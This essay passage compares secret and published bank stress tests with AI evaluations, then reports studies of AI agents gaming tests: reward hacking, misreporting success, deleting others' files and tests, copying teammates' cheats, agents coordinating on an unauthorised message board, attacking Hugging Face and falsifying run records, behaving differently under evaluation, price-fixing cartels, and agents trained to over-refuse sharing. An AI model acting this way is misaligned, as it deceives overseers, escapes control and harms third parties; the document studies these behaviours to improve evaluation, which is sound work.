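Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, argued that publishing the models would require materially higher minimum capital to counteract gaming. In the example, the published test needs a higher pass mark than the secret one, 0.50 compared with 0.29. But Leitner and Williams show that the best published test can be easier than the secret one if banks hardly mind failing, because a secret test then has to be very hard to deter them.

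### When the regulator cannot adjust the test

A regulator may have to set one pass mark for banks that differ a great deal. Suppose that failing the test costs one bank 90 on the loan in the illustration and another bank only 5. The first needs a 90% chance of passing before it lends, and the second needs 33%. With the easier test, good loans pass 80% of the time and bad ones 55%, so the first bank still refuses to make good loans and the second still makes bad ones. Lowering the pass mark would help with the first bank but make the problem with the second worse. Leitner and Williams find that if banks differ enough, and the regulator's score is informative enough, full disclosure is better than secrecy.

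The proof of secrecy's advantage therefore fits the Federal Reserve's situation less well than it might seem. The Federal Reserve applies one minimum and one buffer formula to every large bank, though a card lender and a trading firm may differ greatly in how much they fear a bad result. Under that formula, a bank faces an uncertain capital charge rather than a simple pass or fail, and it weighs that charge against the profit when it decides on a loan. It may still avoid loans that the secret model might misjudge, but the theory probably overstates its caution by assuming all-or-nothing failure.

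The theory also assumes that society loses nothing when a bank fails, but the 2017 version includes a social loss from failure, such as the delay while a bank rearranges its assets. A published test avoids this loss, because a bank that can see its score never proposes an asset that will fail. If the pass mark is fixed and the social loss is moderate, disclosure is best for banks that care very little about failing and for those that care very much. Secrecy works best on banks between these two groups, because it barely restrains the first and scares the second away from good investments.

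A more accurate supervisory model can make either secrecy or disclosure the better choice. In one example with a fixed pass mark, Leitner and Williams mix random noise into the regulator's score. Secrecy is better when noise makes up between 7% and 66% of the score, and disclosure is better outside that range. If the score is nearly free of noise, the regulator can publish it, since the assets that pass are nearly all good. If the score is mostly noise, even a bank with an excellent asset has a high chance of failing, and secrecy deters the bank from investing in it.

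It is harder to establish how much good lending secret stress tests have prevented. Leitner and Williams cite a study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, who found evidence that uncertainty about a US mortgage rule led banks to lend less. This supports the mechanism, but those banks were waiting for regulators to finish a rule, not facing a finished model they could not see. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate secret models could misallocate bank resources at considerable cost. In a statement carried in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the banks' side of the 2024 lawsuit goes further and blames flawed models and secrecy for scarcer and more expensive credit, though the plaintiffs had an obvious interest in saying so. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2025), the Federal Reserve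 claimed only that disclosure would reduce surprises and improve planning. A bank could gain both even if secrecy had never led it to refuse a good loan.

### Revealing part of the score

A regulator can also reveal only part of the information, such as whether the score is above or below a cutoff. The right cutoff depends on whether the bank is too timid or too bold.

Suppose again that the bank refuses a good loan because it has only a 60% chance of passing. There is a 25% chance of failing with a very low score and a 15% chance of failing narrowly. The regulator promises to warn the bank whenever the score is very low. If no warning comes, the bank can rule out a very low score, so the chance of passing rises to 60 ÷ 75 = 80%, and the bank lends.

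A regulator can restrain a bank that is too bold by promising to announce every top score, because silence then means a lower chance of passing. Suppose a bad loan has a 50% chance of a top score, a 30% chance of an ordinary pass and a 20% chance of failing. In a secret test the bank would make the loan, since it passes 80% of the time. If the regulator announces top scores and says nothing about this loan, the chance of passing is only 30 ÷ 50 = 60%, so the bank holds back. The bad loan therefore goes ahead half the time instead of 80% of the time. A good loan with chances of 60%, 32% and 8% still goes ahead after silence, because its chance of passing is 32 ÷ 40 = 80%.

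Under this policy, however, a bank with a top score has nothing left to fear and will make the loan no matter how bad it is. Partial disclosure therefore works best when even the worst loans do only moderate harm.

Warnings are useful when the pass mark is fixed. A regulator who can lower the mark does not need them, because an easier test reassures a timid bank and also passes more of its good loans. Announcing top scores can still be worthwhile for such a regulator. Leitner and Williams write in the published article that some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls cost little. To restrain such banks by secrecy alone, the regulator would have to set the mark so high that many good loans failed. Announcing top scores helps restrain them, so the regulator can set a lower mark.

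A single cutoff is the best of the policies that divide the scores into bands and tell the bank which band it is in. Other kinds of policy can sometimes do better. Under what Leitner and Williams call a single-peaked rule, the regulator urges the most caution when the score is close to the pass mark, and less as the score moves away from it in either direction. Very high and very low scores therefore get the same encouraging message. A bank with a terrible asset has more reason than a bank with a sound one to suspect that its message reflects a very low score. Because the encouraging message no longer guarantees a pass, banks have less incentive to game the test.

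A real supervisor would be very unlikely to adopt this rule, because it would have to encourage some banks to buy assets that it was about to fail. Even the simple cutoff requires the regulator to keep a promise to announce top scores. Once it has seen one, it would rather say nothing, because silence would keep the bank careful. If banks expected it to break the promise, they would learn nothing from its silence. The case for full secrecy over full disclosure is more robust, since it holds even if the regulator cannot commit to a pass mark in advance.

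All of these results describe one bank making one choice about one asset. A real bank takes the test every year and can learn about a secret model from its past results. It can also distort the information it reports, which the bank in this theory cannot do. Zhao, in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, concludes that regulators should disclose more about their models when banks are more inclined to manipulate their reports. Whether the danger of gaming is a reason for secrecy therefore depends on whether the bank games the test by choosing different assets or by misdescribing the ones it has.

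### Why publishing results raises a different problem

A bank that sees the regulator's model learns how it will be judged. When the regulator publishes results, everyone else learns how the bank did, which can do harm even if no bank games the test. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, study how disclosing results can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. People cannot insure one another against a loss once everyone knows who will suffer it.

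Suppose twenty banks each need assets worth 100 to avoid a run by depositors. Ten will turn out to have 120 and ten will have 90, but nobody yet knows which. If all twenty agree to pool their assets, each ends up with 105 and is safe. If a regulator publishes the values first, the ten strong banks have no reason to join, and the ten weak ones fall short.

In worse times, publishing something may be necessary. Suppose ten banks have 110 and ten have 80. The average is 95, so pooling the assets of all twenty would save nobody. If the regulator publishes every value, the ten strong banks are safe and the rest are not. It could instead name a group made up of the ten strong banks and five of the weak ones, without saying which is which. That group averages exactly 100, so pooling its assets can save all fifteen.

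The example assumes that banks don't know their own values. Strong banks that did know would be less willing to join a pool, and the regulator might have to reveal more to persuade them. Still, the example helps explain why publishing results can be useful in a crisis and harmful in calm times. The US test of 2009 is at least consistent with this, since investors already feared the worst.

Goncharenko, Hledik and Pinto (2018) reach a related result by a different argument in *The Dark Side of Stress Tests*. In their theory, publishing information about banks lowers expected risk-adjusted profits for a sizeable share of them, and the effect is stronger for systemically important banks. None of this bears on whether supervisors should publish their models.

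### AI developers under secret tests

The loan example also applies to a developer whose agents must pass a secret test before hospitals can use them. In the drug shortage, an agent with plenty of stock might lend 100 doses to a hospital that is about to run out. A hidden scoring rule could treat the loan as useful cooperation or as collusion between agents. Suppose the developer gains 10 by selling agents that can share and loses 30 if the evaluator blocks them. If the developer puts the chance of passing at 60%, it will train its agents to turn down every request from another hospital. Some patients would then go without a drug that another hospital had in stock.

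The evaluator could make the test easier by tolerating more transfers whose purpose is unclear. Publishing the scoring rule instead would reassure honest developers but also help careless ones. For example, if the rule flags any transfer above 200 doses, a developer could pass with agents that strip a rival hospital's stock through repeated transfers of 199 doses.

The theory's conflict of interest applies well to AI developers, who earn money from capable agents and do not bear all the harm those agents do. But the theory also assumes that the safe choice always passes, and an AI evaluator can design a test where it doesn't. If the evaluator counts missed doses across all eight hospitals, agents that refuse to share get a bad result too. The evaluator can therefore discourage excessive caution without revealing anything, by scoring useless refusals as failures. Bank supervisors have only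 a weak equivalent. The Federal Reserve's projections hold each bank's balance sheet constant so that a bank cannot "shrink to health", as the Federal Register notice puts it, by cutting its lending during the imagined recession, but a bank can still avoid a loan before the test begins.

The assumption that those being tested know their own risks fits AI much less well. Secrecy works on a bank because the bank knows which of its assets are bad and fear makes it act on that knowledge. A developer may have no idea how its agents will behave among agents from other companies, and it cannot hold back a version it doesn't recognise as dangerous. Secrecy might then make developers cautious about everything, which brings the drawbacks of the policy without much of the benefit. It could also lead them to work on predicting the test instead of measuring the risk. Leitner and Williams suggest that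 a bank facing a secret model may pay only for the prediction if that is much cheaper. A developer could likewise build imitations of the likely test and tune its agents to those.

An evaluator can usually set a separate pass mark for each system more freely than a bank regulator can for each bank, which favours secrecy. But a start-up with one product may not survive a failed test, while a large company can wait and try again. If both face the same test, the result about very different banks applies, and publishing more may be better. If the test has no consequences, it gives neither company a reason for caution, whether or not it is secret.

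The best-known sign of excessive caution in AI is that single assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. These refusals make over-cautious agents plausible, but they do not show that secret tests cause the caution. A developer that penalizes harmful answers more heavily than useless ones in training would get the same refusals without any outside test. To separate the two causes, a researcher could have several teams prepare the same agent for the drug-shortage test, show the scoring rule to half of them, and compare how often the finished agents refuse to share doses that their own hospitals don't need.

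## What banks did when they could predict the test

In Leitner and Williams's theory, a bank that can predict its stress test games it. It is hard to tell whether real banks do this, because a bank that gets rid of risky loans before a test also improves its result, and in that case the test has worked as intended. Gaming means improving the result without a matching improvement in safety, so to show it a researcher needs evidence of how safe the bank is as well as its score.

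### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had tied capital requirements to a fully published stress test once before. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee mortgages. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and directed it to base part of their capital requirement on a stress test that anyone with the data could apply. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test and published every equation and coefficient.

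From the third quarter of 2002, OFHEO tested every quarter whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive ten years of bad housing and interest-rate conditions. Both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in use. In September 2008 the government judged both insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. They ran the published equations on data about individual loans and compared predicted defaults with actual ones.

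OFHEO fitted the equations to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted them. Even when given the true path of house prices and interest rates, the equations predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. The predictions were too low partly because small down payments had become much riskier. In the old data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, refitted equations put the ratio at 16. Refitting every quarter on the latest seven years of data would have cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half.

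The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO took its house-price path from a group of southern states between 1984 and 1993. In that path, prices rise by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fall by 11% from their peak. In the real bust, national prices fell by almost 18%, and the fall began immediately. The early rise in the scenario mattered because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

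Frame and colleagues calculated when each version of the test would have projected losses above 0.45% of the guaranteed loans, the capital the companies had to hold against those loans regardless of the test.

| Equations | With OFHEO's house-price path | With the actual path after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
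| Refitted, with more variables | Late 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The published test would have given a warning in the same quarter that the government took over. Correcting either the equations or the scenario alone would have produced the warning about three quarters earlier, and correcting both would have produced it two years earlier. The right-hand column relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. So Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee the size of the bust, but they criticise the scenario's early rise in prices.

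Even the corrected test would have detected the danger late, because it counted only loans that the companies already had. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. In 2002, Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to leave out future loans, arguing that any assumption about them would be speculative.

The evidence suggests that the test mostly became outdated, rather than that the companies gamed it. They had little to gain from a better result. Between 2003 and 2007, the stress test required Freddie Mac to hold capital of less than 2% of its assets, while a separate legal minimum required between 3.0% and 4.5%. A better result would not have reduced the capital it needed, just as it would not for a bank at today's 2.5% floor. Fannie Mae had less room above the stress test's requirement, and its corrected accounts later showed that its capital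 in 2003 had been almost exactly at that level.

The companies' loans also changed less than would be expected if the companies had been gaming the test. The published equations left out credit scores and proof of income, so a company exploiting them would have bought many loans to people with poor scores and little paperwork. Credit scores did slip, with the lowest tenth of new borrowers scoring below 650 in 1999 and below 625 in 2007. Loans with reduced documentation made up around 10% of the companies' holdings in early 2005. But when Frame and colleagues added both variables to the refitted equations, the forecasts hardly changed. Adding local unemployment and county house prices, which the companies could not control, improved the forecasts much more.

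A more direct check would compare the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought after 2002 with loans that other investors bought at the same time. If the two companies had gamed the test, their purchases should have grown fastest where the published equations most understated the risk. There is also little support for the idea that the test made them safer, since its requirement was too low to make them hold extra capital.

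Barr cites the case as a precedent for his warning that published models stop changing. Publication probably contributed, because OFHEO would have had to put any material change out for public comment. But OFHEO was also politically weak. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, lawmakers wrote a condition into the agency's 2005 budget that its director had to leave before it could receive the money. The Federal Reserve funds itself and is much less exposed to such pressure, so it may find it easier to keep a published model up to date.

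### European banks before the tests of 2021 and 2023

The best evidence of window dressing, a temporary change that makes a bank look safer on the date it is measured, comes from Europe. *Gaming the Test?* (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, 2025) uses confidential European Central Bank (ECB) data to study 79 banks that took the 2021 test and 95 that took the 2023 test. It matches each one with a similar bank outside the test. If the tested banks' capital ratios rose by 0.5 percentage points in a quarter and their matches' rose by 0.3, the method would attribute the 0.2-point difference to the test.

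Both tests used balance sheets from December 31. By then, as in the 2025 test, the banks knew the method but not the scenario, though they could guess a good deal about it from earlier tests and consultations with supervisors.

In the last quarter before the test year, the tested banks' capital ratios rose on average by 0.2 percentage points more than those of the matched banks. The 25% of banks with the largest projected falls in capital had raised their ratios by about 2 percentage points, starting two quarters ahead. The 25% with the smallest projected falls showed no significant change.

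The weak banks did this mainly by cutting their risk-weighted assets by about 5%, while their capital stayed fairly stable. A cut of that size doesn't fully explain the estimated 2-point rise in their ratios, since it would raise the average tested bank's ratio from 18% to only 18.9%. Either the weak banks also added some capital or the estimate is too high.

The banks that prepared most did worst, partly because weak banks tend to know they are weak. Nine of the 23 banks in the bottom quarter in 2018 were there again in 2021, and banks that had done badly in one test raised their ratios by up to 2 points before the next. Another likely reason is that the study ranks banks by how far their ratio falls, while window dressing raises the ratio they start from. Suppose a bank has €15 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and loses €5 billion in the scenario. Its ratio falls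 from 15% to 10%. If it first sells €5 billion of risk-weighted assets that would have lost nothing in the scenario, its ratio falls from 15.8% to 10.5%. The bank ends with a higher ratio, but the fall has grown from 5.0 to 5.3 points.

In both years, most of the gain disappeared while the test was still under way. This counts against the innocent explanation that weak banks expected a strict test and reduced their risks early. The banks' liquidity coverage ratio, which compares assets they can quickly turn into cash with the money that might leave in a month, also fell by about 30% before the test. The EU-wide test measures capital and gives little weight to liquidity, but a bank that was becoming more careful in general would have had no reason to let its liquidity fall.

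A researcher could settle this by tracking individual assets. If a bank sold loans in December and bought similar ones in April, it was making its accounts look better for the test. If it stayed out of that kind of lending for years, the test probably changed its behaviour for the better. Supervisors already have a register of individual business loans in the euro area, and Cuzzola and colleagues use it for another part of their study.

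The comparison with untested banks has weaknesses. The EU-wide test covers the largest banks, so even after matching, a typical tested bank in the 2021 sample had about €108 billion of assets, while its match had about €6 billion. Large banks may have other reasons to adjust their accounts in December, although the reported effect is larger than routine year-end adjustments would produce. The two groups may also have been diverging already. A statistical check for this gave a p-value of 0.08, slightly above the 0.05 threshold at which researchers usually conclude that there is a problem.

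The study also found that, compared with untested banks, tested banks' portfolios became less like one another, by about 1% before the test and about 2% during and after it. If the banks had all been exploiting the same flaw in a common method, their portfolios should have become more alike. But European banks project losses with their own models, so each may have had a different flaw to exploit. The change in portfolios lasted longer than the rise in capital ratios, which suggests that banks made some real adjustments along with the temporary ones.

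### US banks around the test

American researchers had reported window dressing earlier. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett and colleagues, 2020) compared US banks that took the test with banks that did not. It found that the tested banks temporarily improved their capital ratios around the tests and cut their dividends by more than the others did.

A lower dividend is harder to call gaming than a temporary sale of assets, because a bank that keeps $500 million it would have paid to shareholders can absorb another $500 million of losses. The cut is window dressing only if the bank makes up for it with a larger payment after the test, so a researcher would need to add up payments over the whole year. The comparison also has the same problem as the European one, since the Federal Reserve tests only large banks.

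Large US banks have also raised their common equity since the financial crisis, from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more, according to Barr, who attributes the rise partly to the stress tests. Temporary adjustments around a single date could not have produced an increase that lasted more than a decade. But regulators tightened other capital rules over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the tests.

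Several studies find that tested banks moved away from risky lending. In *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending*, Bräuning and Fillat (2021) used a sample that ended in 2016, before new capital rules could affect the results. They found that banks cut back on the loans that added most to their losses in the test. Bräuning and Fillat regard this as what regulators wanted, but firms that borrowed from the banks with worse results then invested less. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* reports that the banks most affected by the tests reduced their small-business credit, while total credit to small businesses did not fall, evidently because other lenders made up the difference.

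A third study compared banks near the size thresholds at which the US test begins to apply. According to Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns*, the study found that the test made banks take less risk, but their lending became more concentrated as they moved out of riskier assets.

We would expect all this whether the tests made banks safer or banks were choosing assets to suit the test, since either would lead a bank to drop loans with high projected losses. The two differ in what the bank buys instead. If the new loans look safer only because the supervisory model understates their risk, as Barr fears, the bank has improved its test result without becoming safer. Researchers can check this without waiting for a national recession. When a large employer closes or house prices fall in one region, they can compare loan losses there with what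 the model would have projected for the same conditions.

### Hedges against the test's recession

A hedge is a contract that pays out when something else the bank owns loses value. According to Barr, some banks in the late 2010s bought "macro hedges", many of which would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These contracts were short-term, and cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. For some banks, the hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars.

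A hypothetical bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets might pay $10 million for a three-month option that yields $2 billion if share prices halve. If the test assumes that prices halve at once, the bank can subtract the $2 billion from its losses in the test, which would reduce the projected fall in its capital ratio by two percentage points.

In a real recession, share prices might fall by 15% in the first three months and keep falling for another year. The option would then expire worthless. The bank could buy another, but by then sellers would be worried about a crash and might ask for $200 million. Barr says the hedges were not credible protection because they would have become prohibitively expensive just as the economy turned down.

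Hedging can make a bank safer, and even these contracts would have helped if a crash had come before they expired. Supervisors could tell whether a bank is hedging against a real downturn or just for the test by looking at how long it keeps its protection. A bank that is worried about a recession would hold hedges all year, budget for renewing them at higher prices, and match them to its own weak points, such as a large portfolio of office loans. A bank that cares only about the test would buy whatever pays best in the published scenario and hold it on the balance-sheet date.

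Barr does not name the banks or say how much they saved in total, and he tells the story as part of his argument against disclosure. He adds that supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges, which gives some support to the claim that ordinary examinations can catch gaming. But the banks used these hedges while the Federal Reserve's equations were still secret, and they needed only a rough idea of the recession in the scenario.

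### Two scenarios with nearly the same result

A regulator might add a second scenario to make gaming harder. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for a severe recession and a milder one. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, a working paper for the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the two sets of results for all 30 banks tested.

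Each scenario set paths for 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers in all. There was plenty of room for the two recessions to hurt different kinds of loan. Yet for each bank, a straight line almost perfectly linked the loss rates in the two scenarios. For Bank of America, the line was:

severe loss rate = 1.25 × milder loss rate + 0.65

A loan category that lost 4% in the milder recession would therefore lose about 5.65% in the severe one. Across the 30 banks, lines of this kind explained an average of 96% of the variation in loss rates.

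Part of this is expected, because credit cards lose more than mortgages in almost any recession. But the pattern also held within each type of loan. When Glasserman and Tangirala compared only mortgages across banks, or only card loans, the lines still explained at least 90% of the variation.

The Federal Reserve wrote both scenarios and ran both through its own models, so this result reflects the test more than the banks. It means that the second scenario gave little protection against gaming, because a bank that had arranged its loans to do well in one recession would have done well in the other too. The result does not show that any bank did this.

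The results were also predictable from year to year. Among the 18 banks that took every test from 2012 to 2014, projected dollar losses had a correlation of 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. Much of that reflects size, because large banks lose more than small ones every year. Loss rates, which remove the effect of size, had correlations of 0.84 and then 0.90 across all types of loan once Glasserman and Tangirala left out one extreme value. The correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.98 for credit cards, but only from 0.10 to 0.41 for second mortgages.

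Investors seem to have learned little from the 2014 results. On the next trading day, shares of banks with high projected loss rates did not do noticeably worse than those of other banks. However, the Federal Reserve had also announced that Citigroup had failed the review of its capital planning, which makes the reaction to the loss figures hard to isolate. Banking Dive reported that an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer considered the 2026 results largely anticipated.

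Stress test results can be predictable for innocent reasons. Glasserman and Tangirala note that a bank's result should change little if its loans and the scenario change little, and that banks and supervisors become more practised with time. But they worry that banks that know what to expect may tune their business to the test and take on new risks it doesn't cover.

A very different scenario, kept secret until the balance-sheet date has passed, would help distinguish banks that are safer from banks that have only prepared for the usual recession with falling prices. In a recession with high inflation and rising interest rates, for example, the safer banks should still do fairly well, but the others would lose their advantage. AI evaluators use held-out scenarios, which neither the developer nor the system has seen, for the same purpose.

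*DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a commentary on Risk.net, points out that the regular US test has used only the severe scenario since 2020, so nobody can repeat the 2014 comparison on newer results. The Federal Reserve has separately explored other scenarios that do not affect capital requirements, including one that combined recession with inflation and others in which large non-bank firms failed, according to Barr. The Fed could compare each bank's rank in those exercises with its rank in the main test. A bank that does well only in the main test may have tailored its balance sheet to that test, although its business may just suffer more from inflation than from unemployment.

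### Four ways to game a test

A bank can game a stress test through its timing, its assets, its hedges or its models. Banks can use their models this way when they project their own losses, as they do in the EU-wide test, which an ECB (2019) article describes as possibly prone to gaming for that reason. The four methods require different knowledge, so keeping one thing secret does not stop them all. For example, keeping the supervisor's model secret does not stop a bank that only needs to know the date.

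| Method | What the bank does | What it needs to know | Sign that it is no safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Shrinks its risky assets or delays payments to shareholders until the measurement date has passed | The date | The assets return, or the payments catch up, within months |
| Choice of assets | Buys loans whose risk the supervisory model understates | Where the model is wrong | The new loans lose more than the model projects for the same conditions |
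| Choice of hedges | Buys cheap protection against the recession in the test | The rough shape of the scenario | It lets the protection lapse when the price rises |
| Choice of models | Uses optimistic methods to project its own losses | How much optimism supervisors will accept | It projects smaller losses than other banks do on similar loans |

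## How AI developers and agents game evaluations

A bank can game the US stress test only by preparing for it. An AI developer can also game an evaluation, by training a model on the test items or choosing which results to publish. But the agent may also game the evaluation while it runs, by exploiting the program that scores it or by behaving differently when it recognises the test. Keeping the scenario secret helps against only some of these methods.

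### Training on test items

A language model learns from text and code, much of which developers collect in bulk from the public internet. If this training data includes a test's questions and answers, the model can repeat an answer from memory instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it will do on new problems. A developer could include test items deliberately, but they also get in by accident because they circulate online.

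In June 2026, the software security company Endor Labs asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to repair 200 real flaws in existing programs. The model passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks and the security tests on 19.0% (Compagna, 2026). Endor Labs confirmed cheating on 38 of the 200 tasks, according to Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work*. In almost all of them, the model reproduced a published repair that it had seen in training.

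Memorised answers can inflate a score substantially. Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 tasks, a score of 50%, but 38 of the solutions come from memory. It solves 62 of the other 162 tasks, so its success rate on unfamiliar work is 38%.

Unlike a bank's changes to its balance sheet, training on a test item costs almost nothing and can happen without anyone at the company noticing. Evaluators therefore try to keep their items private, as Gray Swan does for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models. This protection weakens with use. Many leading models run only on servers the developer controls, so the developer receives the text of every item an evaluator runs on them.

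### Reporting the best of several versions

Developers usually train many versions of a model before they release one. If a developer tests them all and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of the drug-ordering agents from the hospital example, and each version would let the hospitals run short of drugs in 6% of test runs. In 200 runs, a version fails 12 times on average, but some will do better by chance, and the luckiest of the ten will typically fail only about 7 times. If the developer reports only that version's result, readers will see a measured failure rate of 3.5% for agents whose true rate is 6%.

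*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta therefore had many versions to choose from, but we can't tell from the number alone how much it gained by choosing.

An evaluator can remove the luck by running the winning version another 200 times and reporting only the second result, which will average 12 failures again. Bank supervisors don't need this precaution because a bank has only one balance sheet on the test date.

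A developer can also choose which test results to report. Compagna points out that Anthropic's headline cybersecurity evaluations mostly measured offensive skill, whereas the Endor Labs test, on which Fable 5 ranked in the middle, measured repair. This need not be gaming, since every company has to pick some tests to report. But a reader who sees only the developer's selection can't tell whether the model is strong in general or only on those tests.

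### Exploiting the scorer

A scorer is the program, or sometimes another AI model, that grades what an agent did. An agent exploits the scorer when it gets a good grade without doing the task properly. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

Evaluators define cheating in slightly different ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI has a language model read the full record of each run and mark the violations. Because the model can miss some, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

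Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

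OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences this large suggest that capable agents need not cheat often. However, a low rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because an agent may have avoided cheating only where it recognised a trap.

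AI agents seem to cheat often on long tasks. The nonprofit evaluator METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). The US standards agency NIST describes similar cases from other evaluators, including models that changed the scoring code and models that searched the internet for a benchmark's answers.

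Agents also do this when nobody is testing them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software for users, and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. The 2% isn't directly comparable to Gray Swan's figures, because test designers choose situations that make cheating more tempting than it is in many everyday tasks.

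Cheating can spread from one agent to others in its group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

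Rejecting the cheat did not stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as failed, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Evaluators would miss this effect if they tested agents one at a time. When they test agents together, they should remove any cheat they detect from the shared record, because other agents can still copy a cheat that is only marked as rejected.

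### The agents that investigated their own scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

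METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, in which the flaw they were supposed to use didn't allow a break-in. These agents could pass only by fooling the scorer, so they all had a use for the same trick.

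The agents worked out the correct flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject any flag an agent had obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents still spent days trying to defeat it, and their search for clues led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The episode fits Leitner and Williams's theory surprisingly well. Uncertainty about the scorer deterred the simplest cheat, which would have worked, but it also made information about the scorer valuable. A bank that wants to predict a secret supervisory model might hire consultants, whereas these agents attacked an outside company to get the information they wanted.

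OpenAI had set up thousands of separate tests, but agents in some of them worked together. Individual scores would not have shown this coordination. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that others could learn from the results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found 9 in which an agent had received work that originated with this coordinator.

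The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own runs. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated, which is a problem for evaluators who rely on such records to catch cheating.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their records, about 1,300 in all, were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. They inferred the motive largely from what the agents wrote, though the messages and the direction of the work support that inference. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those that OpenAI started, so the incident doesn't show how often agents in general would behave this way.

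### Recognising the test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report by AISI staff, distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, which means recognising that the surroundings are artificial. An agent that recognises an evaluation of its conduct may behave better than usual because it expects to be judged, while an agent that only thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

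The second effect appeared in Vending-Bench, a simulated market in which AI agents run businesses and can email one another. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* links many of the model's excuses to its awareness that its actions hurt nobody in the real world. With only 12 runs each, two equally collusive models would differ by this much about one time in ten, so the written excuses are more informative than the difference in counts.

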